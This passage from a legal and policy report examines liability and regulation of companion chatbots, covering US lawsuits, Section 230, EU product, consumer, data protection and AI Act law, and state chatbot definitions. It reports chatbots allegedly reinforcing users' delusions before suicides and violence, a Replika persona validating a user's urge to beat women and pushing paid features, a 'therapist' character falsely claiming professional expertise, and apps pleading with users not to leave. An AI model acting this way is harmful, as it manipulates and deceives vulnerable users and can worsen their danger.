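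Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In one, the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, blames ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve California cases as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage shared questions and evidence, but does not decide whether the claims are sound.

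The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives details of eight of the cases. Five of these involve the deaths of two teenagers, aged 16 and 17, and three adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

Other lawsuits concern violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing in federal court, and a state case concerns his mother's death. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the estate's case because the two cases overlap. On 13 April 2026 the judge refused, ruling only on where the case should proceed. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

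The father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, has filed a similar suit against Google, alleging that Gemini drew his son into delusions that ended in suicide (O'Brien, 2026). Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini had made clear it was AI, and that its safeguards are meant to guide distressed users to professional help. If knowing that Gemini was AI didn't protect Gavalas, an on-screen notice may be a weak defense against a claim that the chatbot was defectively designed.

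Third parties who sue face an extra obstacle because the company may owe them no duty. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court can act faster when the danger is current and identifiable. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

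Private claimants filed five more suits in one week of October 2026, alongside the eight state suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether ChatGPT or Gemini was defective, or whether either had caused a user's death.

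### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If one user defames another on a forum, the victim usually cannot sue the forum. Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over content it helped create or develop, even in part.

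A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. This argument is most plausible when an assistant quotes a web page, much as a search engine shows an extract. Supporters of immunity also worry that a small company could not afford to defend a lawsuit over every bad answer.

A companion chatbot's reply is usually a new sentence that no third party wrote. The company trained the model and gave it a persona, so it appears to have helped develop the content. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated material, and the law's original sponsors have said that it does not. These remarks don't bind courts, but they fit the statute's wording better than the argument for immunity does.

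Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that claimants are suing over design and safety, and that judges have dealt with those claims without discussing Section 230. In *Garcia*, the judge discussed free speech instead. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable reader would take its false statement as fact. That reasoning would not help a chatbot company much in a suicide case, because the harm doesn't depend on the user believing a false statement.

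In July 2026, Google failed to get another defamation suit over its AI's statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court went further, according to Techdirt's *liability* coverage. It treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own content and ordered Google to stop making false claims in them. The order has no force in the United States, but it shows how a court might distinguish a summary from a list of links.

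Recent social media rulings have also made Section 230 less useful to defendants. In August 2026, a federal appeals court in California held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects, in its *section 230* coverage, that the law's main value was in ending weak cases early. Juries had already found against Meta and Google in platform design cases in March. Meta is challenging one of those verdicts, arguing that other people's content had addicted the claimant, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A companion chatbot maker could not easily make that argument, because its own model generates the messages.

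User-made characters are harder to classify. If a customer publishes a character with instructions to encourage self-harm, Section 230 may protect the company from a claim over those instructions. Its protection is much less certain for the model's replies, which Ofcom treats as user content.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An older companion chatbot can still come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it, for example through a major update.

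A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A company that expects lonely or distressed customers may therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that makes spreadsheet software. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model is defective.

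The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. A court could treat a companion's reply as information, like a sentence in an e-book, or as the behaviour of defective software. The second reading seems better because the software produces the reply while it is running, but the EU's highest court may eventually have to settle the question.

Claimants also get help proving their case. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as chat logs or test results, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or likely caused the harm. The company can rebut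 any of these presumptions.

They would help most with questions about the system itself, such as why its filters failed. It is less clear how much they would help with questions about a person's state of mind, because a judge must still be satisfied that the chatbot probably contributed to the injury.

Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised. A user who developed a depressive disorder could claim, but one who became lonelier or spent every evening with a persona probably could not. The same distinction keeps promises such as "feel less lonely" out of medical device law. In product liability, it prevents compensation for the most common harms that critics attribute to companions.

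Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some started late. Germany's cabinet approved a bill only in December 2025, a year before the deadline. Until a country has done so, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, so claimants' rights may differ across the EU for some time.

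### What companies changed during the lawsuits

Character.AI made its largest safety change while *Garcia* was pending. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, and it limited their daily use until then. Teenagers could still create content such as videos and stories with its characters. Giella reports that the company called these changes "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

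The lawsuits probably contributed. By then the company had lost its motion to dismiss and faced suits from several families, and each month of teenage use exposed it to further claims. But in its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The FTC had demanded information in September, California had enacted SB 243 in October, and Australia's regulator had sent its notice less than two weeks before the announcement. Senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before.

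The lawsuits also produced some of that political pressure. In her September testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Legislators got a story and documents from her case, so the influence of the case can't be neatly separated from that of the legislators.

OpenAI's parental controls are easier to connect with a lawsuit. The company announced them a week after the family in *Raine* sued and released them within a month. They let parents link accounts, set quiet hours and receive some alerts about a child in distress. But OpenAI may already have been working on these features, and the publicity may have influenced it as much as the prospect of damages.

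### Liability as a substitute for classification

A government could decline to create a category for companions and leave the courts to decide which designs are unreasonably dangerous. This policy would have the advantage of covering adults and general assistants, and it would adapt as products change. Lawsuits also give claimants access to internal documents. A company that knew of a cheap safeguard and rejected it because users would leave sooner would face a serious risk of losing before a jury.

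But liability works best for severe injuries with a clear record. A family can sue over a death, and a lawyer may take the case for a share of any damages. Few lawyers would do the same for a customer who has gradually stopped seeing friends, and many courts would find no compensable injury. A company could therefore pay less for millions of small injuries than for one death, even if the small injuries did more harm in total.

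Lawsuits are also slow and give other companies little guidance. More than two years after Garcia sued, no trial has established how a companion chatbot should reasonably respond to a suicidal user, and the settlements are confidential. A start-up that goes bankrupt, as Character Technologies did, may also be unable to pay damages in full.

A statute can make lawsuits more effective by setting the standard in advance. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish that a defendant was careless. At least four of the coordinated ChatGPT cases already use such a theory. If a law required every companion chatbot to follow a crisis protocol, a family could point to its absence instead of persuading a jury that a reasonable company would have had one. The family would still have to prove that the missing protocol caused the harm. Liability therefore works better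 as a supplement to classification than as a replacement for it.

### The sample products in court

A claimant could challenge more design choices in the sample app. Its romantic mode, unprompted messages and rewards could all support an argument that the maker increased users' dependence for profit. The slogan could help show that the maker expected lonely customers. But the claimant would have to connect at least one of those features to an actual injury.

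The sample assistant's maker can argue that it sold a tool for many tasks and never promised a relationship. That might affect an ordinary consumer's expectations, but the chatbot use in *Raine* began with schoolwork, and a company that knows people confide in its assistant can foresee some of the risks. Memory and warmth also clearly benefit other users, so a court weighing risks against benefits may be more reluctant to find those features defective.

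| Question in a lawsuit | Sample app | Sample assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product or service in the US? | Unsettled; *Garcia* supports product status for design claims | Unsettled; no ruling yet in the ChatGPT cases |
| Likely design complaint | Paid romance, unprompted messages, rewards, weak age checks | Agreeing with delusions, failing to stop a dangerous conversation |
| Section 230 | Possible defence for user-written character descriptions, doubtful for replies | Possible defence for quoted web pages, doubtful for new text |
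| EU directive | Software product | Software product |
| Dependence without a recognised illness or other injury | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |

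## European Union consumer, data protection and AI law

A companion app sold in the European Union can fall under consumer law, data protection law and the AI Act at the same time, in addition to any rules that apply to it as a medical device, an online platform or a defective product. None of the three has a category for companions. Consumer law applies because a business is selling to the public, data protection law because the business handles information about people, and the AI Act because the product is an AI system. Removing a feature such as a gallery doesn't take the app outside these laws. But each covers only part of what the app does, and a user's dependence on the persona is often outside all three.

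### Consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made, and aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to similar effect. The directive also bans some practices outright, including false claims that a product cures an illness and advertisements that directly urge children to buy. National consumer authorities can act against businesses that break these rules.

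EU consumer law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant. Few people who are in love with a chatbot fit that description. If a company could foresee that a practice would mainly affect people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities judge the practice by its likely effect on an average member of that group. The list doesn't include loneliness, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance says vulnerability depends on a person's situation, according to a 2026 study by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, and a law clinic at SciencesPo, a French university. The guidance isn't binding, but an authority could use it to argue that a newly bereaved customer was vulnerable.

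A European authority has to identify a commercial decision that the practice affected but, unlike the FTC in an unfairness case, does not have to prove substantial injury. Such a decision is easy to identify if a persona persuades a user to buy it a gift, and harder if it persuades her to stay for another hour. In its guidance, the Commission counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. If courts agree, a chatbot's plea not to log off could be an aggressive practice even if the user spends no money.

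### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that handle personal data, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data. Companion makers usually cite their contract with the user as the basis for running the chat. For training their models, they often claim a "legitimate interest", which requires them to show that the interest is genuine, that the data are necessary for it, and that users' rights do not outweigh it.

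The GDPR gives stronger protection to information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, and a companion maker will generally need the user's explicit consent to process it. SciencesPo and BEUC doubt that someone in distress, or influenced by a manipulative design, can give valid consent. The GDPR partly supports this doubt, because consent is not free if refusing or withdrawing it would harm the person. A user has a strong reason not to withdraw consent if she would lose her companion by doing so.

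If a company relies on the consent of a child under 16, a parent must approve it, though member states may lower that age to 13. Companies must also build data protection into their products, which can require age checks.

Three companies' privacy policies suggest that these rules fit companions poorly. Character.AI asks users not to include sensitive personal information in their chats, although many of its characters invite users to share it. Snap does not collect private messages between friends but does collect what people tell its chatbot, My AI, which appears in the same list of chats. Replika treats sharing sensitive information as consent to its use. It also promises not to use messages on the basis of legitimate interest, but elsewhere in its policy it relies on that basis to train its systems on small, anonymised portions of them.

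### The Italian case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating Replika after press reports about the app. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a ban, and Luka blocked the app and website in Italy.

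Replika was supposed to be only for adults. But it asked new users for just a name, email address and gender, and did not block those who said they were children, according to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka said it already had an age gate and kept adult content behind a paywall. The Garante found no age check at registration or during use.

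While trying to get the ban lifted, Luka stopped offering sexual conversations to new users and proposed a paid version for Italy with romantic but no sexual content. The payment card would serve as a further age check. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the ban subject to six conditions, including an updated privacy policy, an age gate and a waiting period to stop rejected children from immediately entering another birthdate.

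The Garante brought formal charges in February 2024. Luka filed no defence and did not ask for a hearing. In its decision of 10 April 2025, the Garante upheld most of the charges, based on how the service had operated on the day of the ban:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including the development of its model.
- Its privacy policy was available only in English, gave no period for keeping data and did not make clear that under-18s were excluded.
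- It had no measures to keep children out, and so collected more data than a service for adults needed.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release of 19 May 2025, *AI* (2025). Luka also had 30 days to correct the remaining faults. Users could still change their birthdate unchecked after registering, and a rejected child could get in by using a private browser window and another email address. Luka did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante has since noted on its website that an appeal is pending, and no judgment appears to have been published.

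### What a privacy case can reach

The ban came much faster than the American lawsuits. The Garante could shut Replika down nationwide without proving that it had injured anyone or waiting for a trial. The fine came 27 months later and concerned a version of the product that no longer existed.

The case was mostly about Luka's documents and its age gate, so an adult who depended on Replika would have gained a clearer privacy policy. The Garante did not decide whether a persona may declare its love or whether Luka may sell romance to lonely people.

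The Garante's decision to fine Luka also left two questions about data unanswered. When the Garante imposed the ban, it suspected that Luka had broken the rules on sensitive data. Luka replied that users give explicit consent by sharing such information spontaneously. The 2024 charges did not include those rules, so nobody ruled on that argument, and Replika's policy still relies on it. The Garante also left the lawfulness of Luka's model training to a separate investigation, which it announced along with the fine.

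The Garante rejected the charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not need a legal basis for processing minors' data because it did not offer Replika to them. A company can therefore avoid the rules on parental consent by declaring its app adults-only, though it must then make a real effort to keep children out.

Luka's lack of a proven European base also limited the order's reach. A company established in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, which leads cases for the whole bloc. Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands but gave no company name or address, and the Garante rejected the claim. The case was therefore national, according to the EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that coordinates European privacy authorities. The Italian order does not protect residents of other countries, though their authorities could each bring their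 own case against Luka.

### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for a list of high-risk uses and requires some other systems to be transparent. Its rules take effect in stages.

| Rule | Start date | Effect on companions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Applies if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
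| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Fall mainly on the model's developer, often a different company |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies unless it is obvious |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | Originally 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Usually none, because companionship is not listed |

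The ban on manipulation comes closest of these rules to addressing dependence, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. An authority must show that the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that the resulting decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not have to show that the company intended that result.

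SciencesPo and BEUC argue that companions break this ban by design, but their reading of the Commission's guidelines shows why that would be hard to prove. Under the guidelines, harm can be psychological, but the examples suggest that a companion breaks the ban when it creates a dependence that could end in self-harm or violence. The ban does not cover milder manipulation. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers only those whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or their social or economic situation. The study concludes that loneliness and grief do not qualify, although many companions are sold to lonely or grieving people.

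The duty to disclose is much easier to meet, because a single notice at the start of the first conversation may be enough.

The AI Act's high-risk list covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. It also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so a companion designed to detect sadness in a user's voice could be high-risk. Text is not biometric data, so inferring sadness from a user's messages would not make a companion high-risk.

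### Two product tests

Both main European product tests found designs that these laws might cover. SciencesPo and BEUC invented three vulnerable users and tested a different chatbot with each for six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026, in sessions of about half an hour. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and used Replika. "Maya" asked a Character.AI "therapist" about an abusive relationship, and "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI.

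Replika moved from friendship to romance without being asked and proposed imaginary dates. As the conversations became more intimate, the app increasingly prompted Mark to pay for features such as selfies and voice messages. When he said he sometimes wanted to beat women, the persona validated his feelings, though it sent helpline details when he mentioned suicide. Maya's therapist claimed professional expertise and promised confidentiality, but never gave her a domestic violence hotline and did not react more urgently when she mentioned a child in the home. My AI refused to flirt with Anna and directed her to outside help, though it sometimes ended distressing conversations abruptly.

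The researchers had no fixed script, and each invented user tried only one chatbot, so the results don't support a ranking of the products. My AI, for example, may have looked safer partly because its invented user, Anna, was a child. The test could reveal manipulative techniques but not prove a breach of the AI Act's main ban, because an invented user can't suffer significant harm. The consumer law arguments are stronger. The researchers consider it potentially misleading to advertise a chatbot as having human qualities, and object to chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

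In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the apps' screens and features more systematically. From more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those built to simulate relationships. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script on each app, from registration through payment to cancellation. Two researchers then independently marked recordings of these sessions for "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether intentionally or not.

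Researchers counted 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information and 100 involved slanted or restricted choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither group, and the researchers disagreed about them more often.

| App | Information and choice patterns | Human-like features | Objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|
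| Replika | 50 | 51 | 0 |
| Nomi | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| HiWaifu | 35 | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | 34 | 18 | 24 |
| Paradot | 31 | 58 | 4 |

All five apps used virtual currencies, which can obscure how much money users are spending. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page. Replika showed the persona behind the payment screen and had it react happily to purchases. When the tester said she was leaving, Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go!"

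These counts do not measure legal breaches. A notification setting that is on by default counts the same as a false claim, and an app with more screens gives researchers more to find. The researchers used the apps only briefly, so they could not see how the apps treat someone after six months. They also found similar complaints in app store reviews, but they searched for reviews that matched their findings, so the reviews do not show how common the problems are.

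Rauh and colleagues make their firmest legal claims about the apps' documents. Linky and Nomi said they could use data for "any purpose", which contradicts the GDPR's requirement that companies specify their purposes. All five apps' terms made users responsible for their own safety, and four let the company change the terms without notice. Rauh and colleagues consider such terms incompatible with EU consumer law. They are more cautious about the AI Act, and only ask whether the dark patterns amount to banned manipulation.

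An authority could act on the documents immediately, without settling hard questions about attachment. But a company could fix them in an afternoon, much as Luka rewrote its privacy policy, and leave the persona unchanged.

### Should companions be high-risk AI?

Rauh and colleagues propose adding AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential" to the high-risk list. Makers of these services would then have to assess and reduce risks before sale, keep technical records, arrange human oversight and report serious incidents. The services would face something like the premarket scrutiny of device law, even if their makers made no medical claim. SciencesPo and BEUC similarly want stricter controls for more immersive companions.

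The proposal would probably require Parliament and the member states to amend the Act, because the Commission can add uses to the list by itself only within the areas the Act already names, and companionship isn't one of them. The amendment would come at a time when the Commission is trying to simplify digital rules and delay the existing high-risk duties.

The wording is also too broad because, like the functional test for medical devices, it would cover the sample assistant as well as the sample app. Narrowing it to products sold for companionship would again give companies a reason to change their marketing. Human oversight is another problem because having a person monitor intimate conversations closely enough to notice dependence would seriously intrude on privacy.

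### The planned Digital Fairness Act

Consumer groups are more hopeful about the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission's planned update to consumer law. The Commission opened a public consultation in July 2025, and in its consumer agenda that November it listed dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation as priorities. It scheduled a formal proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

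SciencesPo and BEUC want the Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation in companions, and to stop chatbots from posing as therapists or doctors. They also raise the possibility of shifting the burden of proof in manipulation cases. This would matter a lot for companions because the company holds the chat logs and the results of its design experiments.

One objection is that the EU already has enough law and too little enforcement. Rauh and colleagues partly agree, since they support the new Act but say authorities could already pursue manipulative sales and unfair terms. Another objection is that "addictive" is hard to define. A message asking how an exam went may be a kindness or a way to bring a teenager back to the app, and the wording may not show which. A ban on specific practices, such as selling an upgrade during an intimate conversation, would be easier to obey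 and enforce, though companies could design around it.

### The sample products in the EU

The sample app's slogan and gifts raise much the same questions as under American consumer law. The maker's greatest risk under the EU directive is the romantic mode, if the app offers it just as a conversation becomes intimate. Using the mode also reveals information about users' sex lives, so the maker should ask for explicit consent before anyone opens it.

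| Law | Sample app | Sample assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Exposed over the slogan, the timing of paid offers and emotional pressure | Exposed mainly over false claims about safety or ability |
| GDPR | Needs a legal basis for chat, memory and training, explicit consent for sensitive data, and age checks if adults-only | Same rules, though users may reveal sensitive facts while asking for practical help |
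| AI Act: disclosure | Must make clear that the persona is AI | Must make clear that it is AI, unless obvious |
| AI Act: manipulation | Banned only if its techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Same test, with less evidence of manipulative design |
| AI Act: high-risk list | Not listed, unless it infers emotions from voice or face | Same |

Under the GDPR, a user of the sample app can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If she does, the maker must stop using the intimate details she shared and delete them unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. The persona might then seem to have forgotten its relationship with her.

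## How the new companion chatbot laws define what they cover

Since 2025, American states have been creating the legal category for chatbots that older laws lack. Five states passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). *The Rest of the West* (2026), also from the Forum, reports nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026.

The legislators all wanted to cover products like Character.AI, but they defined them differently. New York and Oregon list behaviours that build a relationship with the user. California and Washington consider what a chatbot can do, and Nebraska and Idaho cover most public chatbots that imitate human conversation. A product can therefore count as a companion chatbot in Washington but not in Oregon.

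### New York and Oregon: designed for a relationship

New York's 2025 law covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). The system must remember earlier sessions and the user's preferences, which personalises the conversation and keeps the user engaged. It must ask unprompted emotional questions that go beyond a direct reply. It must keep up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user. The legislature joined these behaviours with "and", so the law doesn't cover a product that lacks any of them.

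The word "designed" makes the company's purpose relevant. The best evidence of purpose is usually in system prompts, planning documents and test results, which a state attorney general can demand but a user can't easily get. An outsider can still infer the purpose from the product. A company that gives its chatbot a backstory and has it tell users that it missed them would have trouble arguing that the relationship was unintended.

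Memory is the easiest behaviour to prove, because a user can mention her dog on Monday and check on Tuesday whether the chatbot remembers. A companion maker can't remove memory without spoiling the product. But many general assistants also have memory, so it does little to distinguish companions from them.

The reference to unprompted questions is the weakest part of the definition. A company could avoid it by turning the questions into statements, since "I hope you're feeling less sad today" invites the same answer as "Are you feeling less sad today?" It is also unclear when a question is unprompted. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she failed an exam, and it asks whether she is scared to tell her parents. She prompted the reply, but arguably not the question. If follow-up questions like this count as unprompted, most assistants meet this part of the definition, but if they don't, a companion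 that never starts a conversation may fall outside the law.

The third behaviour, sustaining a personal dialogue, depends partly on the user. An assistant does this whenever someone keeps confiding in it, and its maker could prevent that only by making the assistant change the subject.

Oregon's law has the same structure. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares its wording with California's and Washington's. In Oregon the unprompted questions need only "suggest or concern emotional topics", so "How did the interview go?" is more likely to count there than in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum calls Oregon's definition behaviour-based, because a system has to show the listed behaviours in practice. But the word "designed" is in Oregon's law too, so a claimant whose transcript shows all those behaviours might still need evidence of the company's purpose.

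### California and Washington: able to sustain a relationship

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by exhibiting human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition doesn't depend on the maker's intentions or advertising. A claimant can use her own chats or an expert's test of the product as evidence that it is covered, without seeing the company's documents.

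Almost every modern chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, so disputes will probably concern "social needs", which the law doesn't define. A maker could argue that no chatbot meets these needs, because controlled trials have found only weak evidence that companions relieve loneliness. A company whose slogan is "feel less lonely" would contradict its own marketing by arguing this. A court would probably reject the argument because it would leave the law with nothing to cover, but would then have to decide whether meeting a need means satisfying it or just responding to it.

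The words "including by" are also ambiguous, because the human-like features and lasting relationship that follow them could be examples or requirements. If they are examples, a chatbot that deletes its record of users every night could still be a companion, because one long conversation may meet a social need. If they are requirements, a company could avoid the law by deleting the chatbot's memory, which would ruin a romantic companion but might barely affect a homework helper.

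Washington's definition covers a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It doesn't mention social needs. California makes the capacity to meet social needs an extra condition, which suggests that its definition is narrower, although the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the reference to social needs may make it broader. Washington also leaves "relationship" undefined, and the word could describe a customer's dealings with a bank. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, uses Washington's law as its main example of how broad these definitions can be, and expects that every company will soon talk to consumers through chatbots.

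### Nebraska and Idaho: most public chatbots

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) regulates a "conversational artificial intelligence service", which it defines as software that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Idaho's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) uses almost the same words. Neither definition requires memory, emotional questions or any sign of a relationship, so a regulator can learn most of what it needs to decide whether the law applies by opening the app.

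The main uncertainty is what "primarily" means. The maker of a general assistant could say that its product primarily writes, searches and codes, and that conversation is just how people operate it. The Iowa Legislature's bill *S.F. 2417* would strengthen that argument by covering only software with "the primary purpose" of simulating conversation, because a company can describe its own purpose. The argument is weaker in Nebraska and Idaho, where the legislatures excluded chatbots on narrow topics and business tools. Those exclusions would be largely unnecessary if the legislatures had meant to cover only companions.

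Nebraska's law has seven exclusions and Idaho's has nine. The most important one exempts a chatbot that is a feature of another app, unless that app is itself a conversational AI service. Snapchat's My AI would probably be exempt because it is part of a messaging app, but the same chatbot in its own app would probably be covered.

A companion maker could use this exclusion by moving its persona into a dating app or social network. The sample app's maker might try something similar by promoting the gallery and calling the persona one of its features. A regulator would then have to decide which part of the product is primary, and the company would hold most of the evidence about how people spend their time in the app.

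### New York's second definition and the bills in Congress

In October 2026 New York added a much broader definition without repealing the first. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The name is misleading, because a product can meet this definition without offering companionship. The law also covers everything that meets the first part of the 2025 definition, but it has its own, stricter exemptions instead of the 2025 exclusions.

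In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, as he introduced it in October 2025, combines elements of state laws on both coasts. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. "Facilitates" could include an assistant trained to respond kindly to sad users. The bill would bar minors from using AI companions, so on a broad reading a teenager could lose access to an assistant she mostly uses for homework.

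Rep. Miller-Meeks' *Conversational AI Services Act* instead uses Nebraska and Idaho's term for the regulated product. It also repeats some of the duties in those states' laws almost word for word, including a ban on giving minors points at unpredictable intervals.

### Exclusions and the word "only"

All these states exclude customer service bots in some form. California excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and a few other purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that a bot could lose this exclusion by holding ongoing dialogues, making personalised recommendations or giving customers emotional support. Courts usually expect the party that relies on an exclusion to prove that it applies, so the company might have to show that none of its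 customers uses the bot for anything else.

New York's 2025 law is easier on companies than California's because it excludes a system "used by a business entity solely for customer service". The exclusion depends on how the company uses the bot. If a lonely traveller chats to an airline's bot every night, the airline is still using it for customer service. California's law doesn't specify whose use counts, so the traveller's use might count there.

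The two states treat productivity tools quite differently. New York's 2025 law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could keep that exclusion even if millions of people confide in its product, as long as the company designs and markets it mainly for work. The intended use test in medical device law has the same weakness.

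California's exclusion for "productivity and analysis related to source information" is harder to interpret. The phrase "related to source information" may limit "productivity" as well as "analysis". If it does, the exclusion exempts a tool that summarises documents but not a general assistant. The maker of a general assistant would have trouble relying on the exclusion under either reading, because surveys show that many people don't use assistants only for work.

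Oregon excludes software that operates "solely" for any of several purposes, including education, financial services and the care of patients or residents in a facility. A care home might argue that a chatbot that keeps its residents company is part of their care. If a court agreed, the law would not protect those residents, some of whom are very lonely. The best evidence for the argument would be a contract that limits the chatbot to care work, though the chatbot's conversations might show that it has other uses.

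Washington adds a condition to its exclusion for customer service and productivity bots. The bot must not maintain a relationship across sessions "and generate outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses". It is unclear whether a bot loses the exclusion by doing either or only by doing both.

California and Washington put similar conditions on their exclusions for stand-alone voice devices. An old smart speaker that sets timers qualifies, but a speaker that runs on a language model and remembers its owner may not. Oregon, Nebraska and Idaho exclude voice devices without such conditions. A company there could sell a speaker with a companion chatbot and argue that the exclusion applies even if the owner becomes attached to the chatbot.

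New York's 2026 law has the strictest exclusions. A chatbot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Language models can respond on almost any topic, so to qualify, a company would need filters that users can't get past. Game makers face the same difficulty in California.

### Five products under each definition

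Three more invented products help show where the definitions differ. The first is an airline's customer service bot that remembers earlier complaints and apologises warmly. The second is a maths tutor sold to families, which remembers a pupil's mistakes, encourages her and steers her back to algebra when she goes off topic. The third is a talking bear that runs on a language model, remembers a child and asks how she feels.

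| Definition | Sample app | Sample assistant | Airline bot | Maths tutor | Talking bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Covered | Doubtful | Outside | Probably outside | Covered |
| Oregon | Covered | Doubtful | Outside | Outside | Doubtful |
| California | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered |
| Washington | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered |
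| Nebraska and Idaho | Probably covered | Probably covered | Outside | Probably outside | Doubtful |
| New York, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Doubtful | Probably covered | Covered |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Covered | Doubtful | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered |

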